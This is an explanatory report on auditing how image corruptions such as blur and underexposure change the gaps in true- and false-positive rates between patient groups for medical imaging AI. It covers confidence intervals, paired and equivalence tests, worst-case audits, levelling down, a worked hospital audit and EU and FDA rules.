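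The table shows the FPR gap for "No Finding" on Stanford X-rays, relative to patients aged 60 to 80. A positive number means the model missed illness more often than it did in those patients.

| | BiomedCLIP, original | BiomedCLIP, erased | RAD-DINO, original | RAD-DINO, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | +0.167 | +0.054 | +0.136 | +0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | +0.086 | +0.035 | +0.069 | +0.051 |
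| Over 80 | −0.027 | +0.035 | not given | not given |

With BiomedCLIP, the spread between the highest and lowest age groups fell from 19 points to 5. Patients over 80 had been served slightly better than those aged 60 to 80, but were now served slightly worse. The gap between Black and White patients fell from 0.095 to 0.044, but its interval included zero. AUC fell by about 0.02 for BiomedCLIP and 0.01 for RAD-DINO. As with the synthetic images, the gaps alone don't show how much missed illness fell among younger patients and how much it rose among those aged 60 to 80.

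The oldest group's gap may have changed sign because of how LEACE works. To hide age from every linear classifier, LEACE has to give all age groups the same average on every linear score, including a score for how healthy a patient looks, even though younger patients are healthy more often. Suppose that score averages 2 in healthy patients and 0 in ill ones at any age, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the model calls a patient healthy when the score is above 1. The model then misses 16% of ill patients in every age group. If 60% of younger patients and 20% of older ones are healthy, the group averages are 1.2 and 0.4. Moving both to 0.8 lowers every younger patient's score by 0.4 and raises every older patient's by 0.4, so the model now misses 8% of ill younger patients and 27% of ill older ones.

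In this example, erasure creates a 19-point gap in a model that had none. In a model that already disadvantages younger patients, as BiomedCLIP did, erasure first narrows the gap and can then reverse it for the oldest group. Askari and Golnari's classifiers were not linear, so the effect on them would be less exact.

They did not test the erased models on another hospital's X-rays. They also fitted the erasure on all 15,000 sampled patients, including the test patients, because they meant it as an analysis rather than a method for clinical use. The intervals come from only three random splits of the data. The erasure was also incomplete, because a small nonlinear network could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's altered numbers with an AUC of 0.994.

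Moving to another hospital would probably change the result. The size of the adjustment for each age group depends on how many of its patients are healthy at the hospital where the developer fits it. At a hospital where younger and older patients are equally likely to be ill, the same adjustment would create an unwarranted gap between their scores. Developers could check this by fitting the erasure on Stanford patients, freezing it and the threshold, and measuring each age group's FPR in Boston.

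## Telling a real change in the gap from sampling error

Many of the gaps described so far come from groups with few sick patients. Another sample of patients from the same hospital would have given somewhat different gaps. If a TPR gap widens from 3 points to 8 when images are blurred, an auditor needs to know how large a change could arise by chance.

### The precision of a gap

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value. For a TPR based on n sick patients, it is

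standard error = √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / n).

With 200 sick patients and a TPR of 80%, this gives 2.8 points. The errors in two separate groups are independent, so their squares add, and the gap between two such groups has a standard error of √(2 × 0.16/200) = 0.04. The 95% interval is 1.96 times that on either side, or about ±8 points. The smaller group largely determines the precision:

| Sick patients in group 1 | Sick patients in group 2 | 95% interval for the TPR gap |
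|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | 50 | ±12.4 points |
| 2,000 | 50 | ±11.2 points |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | ±2.5 points |

FPR gaps can usually be estimated more precisely than TPR gaps, because most patients don't have the condition. At a prevalence of 10%, a group with 200 sick patients has 1,800 healthy ones. If each group is this size and has an FPR of 10%, the interval for the FPR gap is only ±2 points. This may partly explain why Lotfinia and colleagues found many significant race gaps in FPR but none in TPR within either hospital.

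Estimates for very small groups are too imprecise to be of much use. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of an early warning system, reports a TPR of 67% for a group of 42 people, with an interval from 44% to 88%. The published rates are consistent with 12 correct flags among 18 positive cases. *Access Denied* (2025) found that cutting an audit's sample by 70% could make a small disparity appear to affect the wrong group.

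The usual way to calculate such intervals is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples with replacement from the test patients and recalculates the rate for each one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable in extremely small groups. If a model finds all 18 sick patients in a group, every new sample has a TPR of 100%, so the interval has no width. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, runs from 82% to 100% in this case. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the Wilson interval for TPR.

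### Why the highest-minus-lowest gap is too large

With more than two groups, studies often report the gap as the highest rate minus the lowest. Even if the model works equally well for every group, the estimated rates will differ by chance, and the gap tends to grow with the number of groups.

Suppose a test set contains 800 sick patients, the true TPR is 80% in every group, and the groups are equally large.

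| Groups | Sick patients per group | Average gap from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 2 points |
| 4 | 200 | 6 points |
| 8 | 100 | 11 points |
| 16 | 50 | 20 points |

An auditor who split the same patients first by sex and then by sex and age band could conclude that the model was much less fair by age, although it is equally fair under both splits.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this problem affects all six of the summary measures they examined. They simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, and every measure overestimated the true differences. For the variance between groups, the excess has a simple form:

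expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

An auditor can therefore subtract the last term. But bootstrapping the corrected variance brings the problem back, because each resample adds a second round of sampling error to the error already in the data. In a simulation with 100 equally well-served groups of 50, the supposed 95% intervals for the corrected variance never contained the true value of zero. Lum and colleagues subtracted both rounds of error, and the intervals then contained the true value 99.7% of the time. On a standard income dataset, the uncorrected intervals showed clear TPR differences by race and age, but the doubly corrected ones included zero.

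A corruption can also widen the gap that arises by chance. With four groups of 200 sick patients each, this gap averages 5.8 points at a TPR of 80% and 7.1 points at 60%, because rates nearer 50% vary more between samples. If noise lowers every group's TPR from 80% to 60%, the measured gap will grow by 1.3 points on average, even though the noise harms all groups equally. Signed gaps between two fixed groups don't have this bias.

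### A resampling test

Lotfinia and colleagues estimated the chance gap directly from their test patients. Their test works as follows.

1. Fix the model and its threshold. Calculate each group's rate on the full test set and subtract the lowest from the highest to get the observed gap.
2. Draw patients at random, with replacement, until the draw contains as many patients as the test set. Each time a patient comes up, include all of that patient's images.
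3. Calculate each group's rate in the draw and subtract the same group's rate on the full test set. This recentring removes any real difference between the groups and leaves only chance deviations.
4. Subtract the lowest deviation from the highest to get a chance gap.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is 1 plus the number of chance gaps at least as large as the observed gap, divided by 1 plus the number of usable draws.
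6. Correct the p-values for the number of tests.

Suppose three groups have TPRs of 80%, 76% and 70%, so the observed gap is 10 points. In one draw, their TPRs are 82%, 75% and 73%. These differ from the observed rates by +2, −1 and +3 points, so the chance gap, the largest deviation minus the smallest, is 4 points. If 20 of 1,000 chance gaps are 10 points or more, the p-value is 21/1,001, or 0.021.

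Recentring is necessary because an ordinary bootstrap interval for this kind of gap nearly always excludes zero. For one pneumothorax model, the test found no significant race gap in AUC (corrected p-value 0.54), although the measured gap was 0.041 and its bootstrap interval, 0.017 to 0.112, excluded zero.

The correction in the last step matters a great deal in corruption tests. An audit with 15 corruptions, five severity levels and two error rates involves 150 tests. If no gap really changed, seven or eight tests would still be significant at the 5% level on average. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, m, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. Lotfinia and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which aims to keep false findings to 5% of all significant ones. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the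 next with 2 × 0.05/m and so on. With p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, the first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg, but only the first is under Bonferroni.

No correction helps if the auditor looks at the results first and then tests only the groups that stand out. Sutariya and Petersen (2025) warn against this practice in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging. Picking the corruption with the most striking result creates the same problem.

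### What happens when the test is altered

Lotfinia and colleagues used the shuffled race labels described earlier to check both this test and a simpler one that treats every image as independent. Any gap between shuffled groups is due to chance, so a sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. The table shows how often each test did so, before any correction for multiple tests. The last row comes from the runs with added noise.

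| Shuffled race labels | AUC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients resampled | 6.2% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Images treated as independent | 13.3% | 20.7% | 52.0% |
| Patients resampled, noise in the smallest group | 63.8% | 49.7% | 32.5% |

Treating images as independent made about half of the FPR tests significant when there was no real difference. A patient who has four X-rays without pneumonia may trigger four false alarms for the same reason, such as an old scar, so the four images contain less information than images of four different patients. For the real race, sex, age and insurance groups, resampling patients made the typical chance gap 2.1 times as large for FPR, 1.4 times for TPR and 1.2 times for AUC. Sutariya and Petersen avoided the problem in their chest X-ray example by keeping one image per patient, which is simpler but discards data.

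The noise in the last row was as large as the natural spread of the scores. With half as much noise, the test detected the AUC gap in only 25% of runs, compared with 9% of the matching runs without noise. A hospital could therefore get a non-significant result even when a scanner fault affects one small group.

### Comparing the same patients twice

These tests compare groups on one set of scores. A corruption test produces two scores for each patient, one from the clean image and one from the corrupted copy, and pairing them gives a much more precise estimate of the change in the gap.

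Suppose each of two groups has 200 sick patients and a clean TPR of 80%. Under blur, the model loses 8% of each group's sick patients, whom it flagged on the clean images, and gains 2% whom it had missed. The TPR falls to 74% in both groups. The other 90% of patients have the same result on both versions, so they add no uncertainty about the size of the fall. For one group,

squared standard error of the change in TPR = (lost + gained − (lost − gained)²) / n = (0.08 + 0.02 − 0.06²) / 200 = 0.00048.

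Adding the two groups and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.031 for the change in the gap. An auditor who treated the clean and blurred results as coming from different patients would add four separate sampling errors instead:

√(2 × 0.16/200 + 2 × 0.1924/200) = 0.059.

To reach the same precision without pairing, the audit would need 3.7 times as many patients.

Suppose instead that, among all sick patients in group 2, the model identifies 17% only without blur and 1% only with blur. The group's TPR then falls by 16 points, and the gap changes by 10 points. The 95% interval for the change in the gap is 3 to 17 points in a paired analysis and −2 to 22 points in an unpaired one, so only the paired analysis detects the change.

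Crossover clinical trials use the same principle. Each patient receives both treatments and acts as their own control, which, according to FDA guidance, can markedly reduce the number of patients needed. Their main weakness is that the first treatment may still have an effect during the second. A fixed model doesn't have this problem, because its score for a blurred image doesn't depend on whether it has already processed the clean one.

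Treating two analyses of the same data as independent can hide a real difference between them. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) compared two analyses of the same car insurance prices to test whether insurers used other variables as a stand-in for race. The standard formula, which assumes independence, flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the correct formula, the difference was statistically significant for all 34 and large enough to matter for 16.

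A related mistake is to test the gap separately on clean and corrupted images. If the gap is 5 ± 8 points on clean images and 10 ± 9 on blurred ones, only the second is significant. But the change is 5 ± 6 points, so we can't conclude that blur widened the gap.

Pairing also works with the resampling test. To compare two training methods, Lotfinia and colleagues calculated the gap for both models on the same 1,000 draws of patients and tested the difference. A hospital can do the same with one model and two versions of the images. If the noise is random, it should also repeat the corruption several times and average the results for each patient, because five noisy copies of 200 patients' images are still a sample of only 200 patients.

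The test must also compare the groups' changes with each other. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) describes a paired test that randomly flips the sign of each difference. This test would show whether blur changes the TPR when applied to clean and corrupted results. An auditor can test whether blur affects one group more by shuffling the group labels while keeping each patient's two results together.

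### When a gap counts as stable

A change that is not significant may still be large. With 200 sick patients per group, as in the example above, an observed change of 2 points has a paired interval from −4 to +8. The data are compatible with no change, but also with 8 more missed cases per 100 sick patients in one group than in the other.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring evidence that the gap is stable. The auditor sets a margin of acceptable change in advance, say 5 points in either direction, and calls the gap stable only if the data rule out a larger change. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), two treatments count as equivalent if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within the margin. This limits the risk of falsely claiming equivalence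 to 2.5%.

Huang and Hooker recommend equivalence tests for fairness audits, with three outcomes: pass, fail and insufficient information. With a margin of 5 points, the tests could work as follows.

| Change in the gap | 95% interval | Significant change? | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 point | −2 to +4 | No | Pass |
| +2 points | −4 to +8 | No | Insufficient information |
| +3 points | +2 to +4 | Yes | Pass |
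| +12 points | +6 to +18 | Yes | Fail |

The two middle rows show that a significance test can be badly misleading. One change is not statistically significant even though the gap may have widened by 8 points, while the other is significant even though the gap almost certainly changed by less than 5 points.

Showing equivalence requires a lot of data. With the loss and gain rates above, 200 sick patients per group give an interval of ±6 points, so the audit could never pass at a margin of 5 points, even if the observed change were zero. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true gap is unchanged, the audit would need about 810 sick patients per group, or 8,100 patients per group at a prevalence of 10%. Without pairing, it would need nearly 3,000 sick patients per group.

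A tiny group can appear to pass easily. If none of 18 sick patients' results change under blur, the formula gives a standard error of zero. But the true share of patients whose results would change could still be as high as 15%.

The margin should depend on the harm that a change would cause, and 5 points may be too wide for a dangerous disease. An auditor who sets the margin after seeing the results can always choose one that the model passes. If the hospital wants to claim stability for both TPR and FPR, or for every pair of groups, each comparison has to pass. According to the FDA guidance, no correction for multiple tests is necessary when all of them must succeed, but requiring this takes a larger sample.

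*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also allows a tolerance, but its test assumes the gap is within that tolerance and looks for evidence that it isn't. This suits an auditor who wants to flag violations. A small sample will rarely provide such evidence, so a model that isn't flagged has not been shown to be fair.

Careless measurement makes a model more likely to pass a corruption test when it should not. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial that cannot detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. Wrong group labels have the same effect in a corruption test. If 10% of the patients in each of two equally large groups are recorded in the other group, a true 10-point change in the gap appears as 8 points. Very mild blur would also make the gap look stable.

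### Worst-case audits

An equivalence test covers only the corruptions that the auditor tried. Ehyaei and colleagues proposed a broader check, which bounds the gap over every dataset that is sufficiently close to the test set. They measure closeness with the Wasserstein distance. In its simplest form, this is the smallest average distance by which patients' inputs would have to move to turn one dataset into the other. Patients may not change group or true condition. A model passes if

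the largest gap in any dataset within distance δ of the test set ≤ ε,

where the auditor chooses both δ and ε. An earlier section described the version in which each input can move by at most δ. Limiting only the average movement lets an adversary spend the whole allowance on a few patients.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients, including 100 sick patients in group 2, and the adversary may move scores by 0.005 on average, or 5 in total. If 20 of the sick patients in group 2 score just under 0.25 above the threshold, the adversary can push all 20 below it without changing anyone else's score. Group 2's TPR then falls by 20 percentage points, although the average movement is tiny.

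#### The guarantee

The method also addresses sampling error. To show how large this error can be, Ehyaei and colleagues trained one model per dataset and measured its fairness on 10,000 random samples of 1,000 people each. Measured fairness varied widely on some datasets, especially one on home-equity loans. They then proved that, with a large enough test set, the worst gap near the sample is very likely to be at least as large as the true gap in the population the sample came from.

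As stated, this theorem covers the population behind the sample, without any further corruption. To cover corruption too, the auditor has to enlarge δ by an amount that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. That amount depends on constants that grow with the model's complexity, so a neural network could require a very large sample. The proof also assumes that the group and diagnosis labels are correct and that patients don't cluster too densely at the decision boundary.

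In 10,000 trials on the loan data, the worst-case estimate was usually above the true gap, as intended. The two health datasets in the experiments contained insurance claims and survey data, not medical images.

#### Distance and realism

A small distance between the original and corrupted images doesn't necessarily mean a mild corruption. Suppose an X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, and distance is the square root of the summed squared changes. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 gives a distance of 22.4, while blacking out a 10-by-10 patch of brightness 0.5 gives a distance of only 5. A limit of 10 would therefore allow the blacked-out patch, which could hide a small tumour, but exclude the slight overexposure, which would leave the tumour visible.

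The set of nearby datasets also includes many that no scanner would produce, such as one where only the images of borderline patients in a single group are altered. Passing is therefore a strong result, but a model that fails may still handle ordinary blur well.

Pairs of clean and corrupted images can help in choosing δ. The average distance between each image and its corrupted copy is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two sets, so setting δ to that average covers the corruption. For a change such as overexposure, however, the average may be so large that the bound allows almost any gap.

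### Unstable audits of individual fairness

Audits of individual fairness check whether similar people receive similar predictions. They often compare each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours, the people whose recorded data are most similar to theirs. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, shows that small errors in the data can change who these neighbours are. The audit's result can then change even if every prediction stays the same.

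If each person's data move by at most a distance e, the distance between two people changes by at most 2e. A neighbour can therefore appear up to 2e farther away and an outsider up to 2e closer, so the neighbours are certain to stay the same if the nearest outsider starts more than 4e farther away than the farthest neighbour. In experiments on income, bank marketing and reoffending data, Maity found that larger perturbations replaced more neighbours and made the audit's results less stable, most of all in the reoffending data.

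TPR and FPR gaps don't depend on neighbours, so this instability doesn't affect them. But a hospital that runs both kinds of audit on noisy records should keep using the neighbours identified in the clean data. Otherwise, it could mistake a change in the comparison group for a change in the model's behaviour.

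## Auditing fairness separately from overall accuracy

A hospital that has measured how blur changes each group's TPR and FPR still has to decide whether to use the model. Overall accuracy is a poor basis for that decision. With several groups,

accuracy = the sum, over all groups, of share of patients × [prevalence × TPR + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − FPR)].

Overall accuracy weights a group's true-positive rate by the group's share of patients multiplied by the disease prevalence within the group. If a group makes up 10% of patients and 10% of its members have the disease, that weight is only 0.01.

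Suppose a test set has 10,000 patients, 1,000 of them in group 2. Prevalence and FPR are 10% in both groups throughout.

| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | TPR gap (group 1 minus group 2) | Missed cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 80% | 80% | 0 | 200 | 89.0% |
| Noise harms group 2 only | 80% | 50% | +30 points | 230 | 88.7% |
| Noise harms both groups | 50% | 50% | 0 | 500 | 86.0% |

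When noise harms only group 2, the gap in true-positive rates grows by 30 percentage points, but accuracy falls by only 0.3 percentage points. If the noise also removed 30 of the 900 false alarms, accuracy wouldn't change. When noise harms both groups equally, the gap stays at zero even though the model misses half of all sick patients. An audit therefore needs both the gap and each group's rates.

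### Levelling down and the worst-served group

Researchers disagree about whether a narrower gap can justify worse results for the better-served group. Suppose a developer can choose between three models that all have the same FPR in both groups.

| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | Gap | Lowest TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 75% | 10 points | 75% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| Model C | 95% | 76% | 19 points | 76% |

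Equal opportunity favours model B, although it misses more cases than model A in both groups. The main alternative is minimax fairness, which selects the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible:

chosen model = the model h that minimises max over groups g of error(h, g).

If error is measured by the FNR, model C is best under this criterion because its worst-served group has an FNR of 24%, compared with 25% for model A and 30% for model B.

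Hardt and colleagues argued for equal error rates partly because the requirement gives decision makers an incentive to improve the model. It shifts the burden of poor classification from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. This works better for a lender, who loses money until the model improves, than for a hospital, where model B's extra misses harm patients. A stronger argument in medicine is that a gap often indicates a correctable fault, such as worse images or incomplete records in one group. Equality also matters more when patients compete for the same resource. If flagged patients get the next available scan, model C's better detection in group 1 can delay scans for patients in group 2.

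*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues against levelling down. It calls the pursuit of equal rates, whatever their level, "strict egalitarianism by default", and argues that this defeats the field's aim of improving outcomes for disadvantaged groups. It also finds that researchers don't currently do the measurement or analysis that would justify levelling down in practice, and proposes a framework based on harms instead.

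Minimax fairness has problems too. It ranks model C above model A because TPR rises by one point in group 2 and ten points in group 1, even though the gap between the groups nearly doubles. If one group's disease is harder to detect, that group's TPR may barely change whatever the developer does, and the criterion then gives little guidance about the other groups. The criterion also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model that flags everybody has a worst-group TPR of 100%.

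*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) compared standard training with methods that equalise error rates and methods that aim to help the worst-served group. None did better for that group than simple data balancing, which shows the network examples from each group equally often.

Three of the equalising methods add a penalty to the training objective when the groups' scores differ. As Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty, the TPR and FPR gaps for "No Finding" in the Boston data shrank to zero, but AUC fell sharply and the predicted probabilities became less accurate. No group improved on one measure without a matching loss on another. The labels were also poor, as the labelling software had scored an F1 of only 54% for "No Finding" in earlier evaluations on those data. Error rates that are equal against the labels therefore may not be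 equal against the truth.

Later results are more mixed. Yang and colleagues closed a large age gap with two such methods while keeping a similar AUC, but the benefit did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same methods, GroupDRO, on rare X-ray findings. In the Boston data, GroupDRO gave the worst-served group a higher FNR than standard training did, whether patients were grouped by sex, age, race or insurance. In the smaller VinDr-CXR dataset, it lowered the worst-served group's FNR, both when patients were grouped by sex and when they were grouped by age.

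In a corruption test, nobody has chosen to level down, and the detections lost in one group do not help the other. Even an auditor who values equality for its own sake has to count the extra missed cases. The audit also needs to show how far each group's rate has fallen, because the gap and the worst group's rate can miss this harm. For example, if noise lowers group 1's TPR from 90% to 70% and leaves group 2's at 70%, the gap closes and the worst group's rate stays the same.

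### Scores that combine performance and disparity

Some researchers put performance and disparity into a single number. Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, do this for models that write reports on medical images. They warn that a model that performs equally badly for every group has a small gap and so misleadingly looks fair. They therefore divide performance by disparity:

score = mean performance across groups / (1 + gap).

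This score does penalise a model that is weak in every group. If the TPR is 0.50 in both groups, the score is only 0.50. But it can still hide a general decline, as in this invented example.

| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | Mean | Gap | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.667 |
| Blurred images | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.670 |

Blur makes the model worse for both groups, yet the score rises slightly. Closing a gap of 0.20 lowers the denominator from 1.2 to 1, which is enough to offset the loss of a sixth of the mean TPR. The formula provides no justification for this trade-off between missed cases and equality.

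The exchange rate also depends on the units. If the auditor enters the same TPRs as percentages, the score is 80/21 = 3.8 on clean images and 67/1 = 67 on blurred ones, so blur seems to make the model nearly 18 times better. The score also stays the same if the two groups swap rates. The score may help a developer sort through many candidate models, but a hospital needs each group's rates.

### An audit in seven steps

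Suppose a hospital is auditing a model that flags pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The test set has 10,000 patients in each of two groups, and 1,000 in each group have pneumothorax.

1. **Choose the harmful error.** A missed pneumothorax can be fatal, so the hospital looks first at TPR. It also limits the FPR, because too many false alarms would overwhelm the radiologists.
2. **Choose corruptions from the clinic's own quality records.** The hospital's log shows that 8% of its X-rays are underexposed and that patient movement blurs 5%. The auditors imitate the median case of each and the worst tenth. If the log shows worse images in one group, they match the noise to each group.
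3. **Freeze the model, the threshold and the limits.** The auditors write down four limits before they see any results. No group's TPR may fall by more than 5 points, no group's TPR may be below 80%, the TPR gap may not change by more than 5 points in either direction, and no group's FPR may exceed 12%.
4. **Run paired tests.** Each patient's clean and corrupted images go through the same model, and the auditors calculate intervals for the changes.
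5. **Report the rates separately.** The report gives each group's TPR and FPR, the number of patients behind them, the signed gaps and the worst group's rate.
6. **Repeat with a reset threshold.** The auditors choose a new shared threshold on the corrupted images by the original rule, here an overall FPR of 10%. This shows how much of the damage is a shift in scores.
7. **Apply the limits.** A comparison passes only if its whole interval is within the limit. If the interval is too wide to decide, the hospital needs more patients.

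The table gives the results for the median severity. The FPR is the same in both groups.

| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | TPR gap (group 1 minus group 2) | FPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85% | 85% | 0 | 10% | 89.5% |
| Underexposed, original threshold | 70% | 70% | 0 | 3.7% | 93.7% |
| Underexposed, reset threshold | 85% | 85% | 0 | 10% | 89.5% |
| Blurred, original threshold | 77% | 59% | +18 points | 6.9% | 90.6% |
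| Blurred, reset threshold | 83% | 67% | +16 points | 10% | 88.5% |

At the original threshold, accuracy rises under both corruptions because the model produces fewer false positives. But underexposure doubles the number of missed cases, and blur increases group 2's false-negative rate from 15% to 41%.

Underexposure passes the limit on the gap (the interval for the change is about −3 to +3 points) but fails both limits on TPR. Resetting the threshold fixes this completely, so underexposure only lowers the scores. The hospital could ask the manufacturer for a lower threshold on images whose files record a low exposure, then confirm the result on real underexposed X-rays.

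Blur fails at both thresholds. After the reset, the interval for the change in the gap is about 13 to 18 points, and group 2's TPR is still well below 80%. A separate threshold for group 2 would not help, because blur has made the ranking of that group's patients less accurate. Raising the group's TPR to 83% would raise its FPR to 22%.

If the worst tenth of each corruption gives the same results, the model passes conditionally. The hospital may use it on sharp X-rays, and on underexposed ones once it has validated the new threshold. Staff should repeat blurred X-rays or send them straight to a radiologist. The hospital then has to check whether one group waits longer as a result, since blur may be more common in some groups than others.

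Averaging over all the hospital's images would have hidden the failure. If 5% of each group's X-rays are blurred and the rest have no gap, the overall gap is 0.9 points. Among 1,000 sick patients in each group, 50 have a blurred image. At the original threshold, the model misses about 13 more of those 50 in group 2 than it would if their images were clear, and about 4 more in group 1. Setting limits for each corruption separately reveals the failure, and auditors can then use the corruption's frequency to estimate how many patients it affects.

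#### What each outcome calls for

In the table below, the level "falls" if any group's TPR drops by more than the limit, and otherwise it "holds". The gap "holds" if it changes by no more than the limit.

| Level | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Accept the model for this corruption and severity, if every group's rates are also acceptable in themselves. |
| Holds | Widens | Check whether the group that gained also has more false alarms. If so, reset the threshold. If not, find out why only one group gained. |
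| Holds | Narrows | Accept the change if the worse-served group gained without extra false alarms. |
| Falls | Holds | Reset the threshold. If the level doesn't recover, stop using the model on such inputs for everyone. |
| Falls | Widens | Stop using the model on such inputs. Check whether a new threshold helps, and improve the images or the model if it doesn't. |
| Falls | Narrows | Treat this as levelling down. Respond as for any other fall, and don't report the narrower gap as an improvement. |

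The hospital should treat a gap that reverses as a widening, even if its size is unchanged.

*From Biomedical Datasets to Fairness-Aware Recommendations* also ends its audit with a decision category instead of a score. The categories range from returning to data preparation, through benchmark-only use and external validation, to supervised clinical evaluation. It warns that a repair can narrow a gap while lowering the TPR, which corresponds to the last row of the table. Its listed stages don't include testing on degraded inputs, so a hospital would have to add that test.

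### What a lower threshold costs

In the invented audit, the new threshold for underexposed images restored the original FPR. Lowering a threshold to find more cases on ordinary images raises the FPR, as Pham and colleagues found. For one trained model per dataset, they changed only the thresholds for rare findings. They replaced thresholds that maximised F1 with ones that maximised the lowest TPR of any group, while keeping at least 5% of the flags for each finding correct in the validation data.

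| | VinDr-CXR, original | VinDr-CXR, new | Boston, original | Boston, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average FNR for rare findings | 47.1% | 26.9% | 86.6% | 74.1% |
| FNR in the worst-served sex group | 50.7% | 15.7% | 91.2% | 79.5% |
| FNR in the worst-served age group | 63.3% | 13.3% | 98.3% | 87.3% |
| Flags for rare findings per 100 X-rays | 4.9 | 38.9 | 6.4 | 19.3 |

However, the number of flags rises eightfold in VinDr-CXR and threefold in Boston, where the model still misses about three quarters of rare findings. Requiring 10% of flags to be correct adds far fewer flags in Boston, raising them only from 6.4 to 7.1 per 100 X-rays, while the average false-negative rate falls to 81.1%.

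The VinDr-CXR percentages should be read with caution because the test set has only 56 rare findings. The average weights five types of finding equally, although one has 19 cases and another, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), has three. The published rates are consistent with 9 missed cases out of 56, or 16%, while the average in the table is 26.9%. Two missed cases of atelectasis would account for half of that average. The miss rates for the worst-served groups are also lower than the average for everyone, probably because sex is missing for about half of the test images and age for 69%. An audit should report the number of cases behind every rate and the number of patients without a recorded group.

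### Checking the dataset before training

An audit of a finished model can come too late to fix the cause of a gap. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that examines the data before anyone trains a model. For each recorded attribute, such as age or image size, it estimates utility, which is how strongly the attribute is associated with the diagnosis, and detectability, which is how well a model can infer the attribute from the image or record. A model could use an attribute that is high on both as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

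In a dataset of 25,331 skin images, the highest-risk attributes were the year of collection and the image's original height and width, which can reveal the camera or clinic. Their utility was about 0.05, against 0.003 for sex and zero for skin colour. Drenkow and colleagues estimated that a model relying on such a shortcut could lose about 0.2 in AUC if the association disappeared.

Mathias Unberath, one of G-AUDIT's developers, gave an example in The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*. If a cancer clinic and a general clinic use different cameras, a model can learn to associate image quality with cancer, and then fail on smartphone photographs. A change in image quality could then move the cancer score even when the lesion remains clearly visible. A hospital could therefore use G-AUDIT's results to add corruptions, such as a change of resolution,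 to its list.

G-AUDIT doesn't measure TPR or FPR, so it can't replace the audit above. Zero utility for skin colour means that skin colour is not associated with cancer in that dataset, but a model trained on few images of dark skin could still miss more cancers on dark skin.

### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The EU AI Act and the FDA's guidance on AI devices cover subgroup performance and robustness separately. Neither explicitly calls for each group's error rates on degraded inputs.

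The AI Act classes most AI medical devices that need an outside conformity assessment as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, it requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and as resilient as possible to errors and faults (Article 15). Developers must also examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination (Article 10). The instructions for use must describe, where appropriate, the system's performance for specific groups (Article 13). A manufacturer could meet these duties by reporting group results on clean images and robustness results for all patients combined.

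These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives the new date for AI in products such as medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The final duties could also be narrower. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* explains that the European Commission may limit the Act's requirements where a sector's own law already has similar rules on AI.

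The US FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) comes closer to the audit described here. It recommends that manufacturers fix their success criteria in advance and analyse results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment (such as camera brand). It also recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data", as appropriate to the risk. But its section on performance validation doesn't recommend combining these analyses, for example by reporting women's and men's TPRs on images from an older scanner.

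The draft also doesn't recommend including enough patients for a statistically powered test in each subgroup, unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. It recommends only "reasonable numbers" of patients, so a submission could follow the recommendations and still have far too few to show that a gap is stable.

The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA hasn't finalised them. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising them is a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The draft guidance on pulse oximeters is in the second tier of priorities. For generative AI devices, the FDA (2026) has so far issued only a discussion paper.

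TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, has one item on reporting performance for key subgroups and another on how users should assess and handle poor-quality or missing inputs. Researchers can complete both items without testing whether poor-quality inputs change the performance gap between subgroups.
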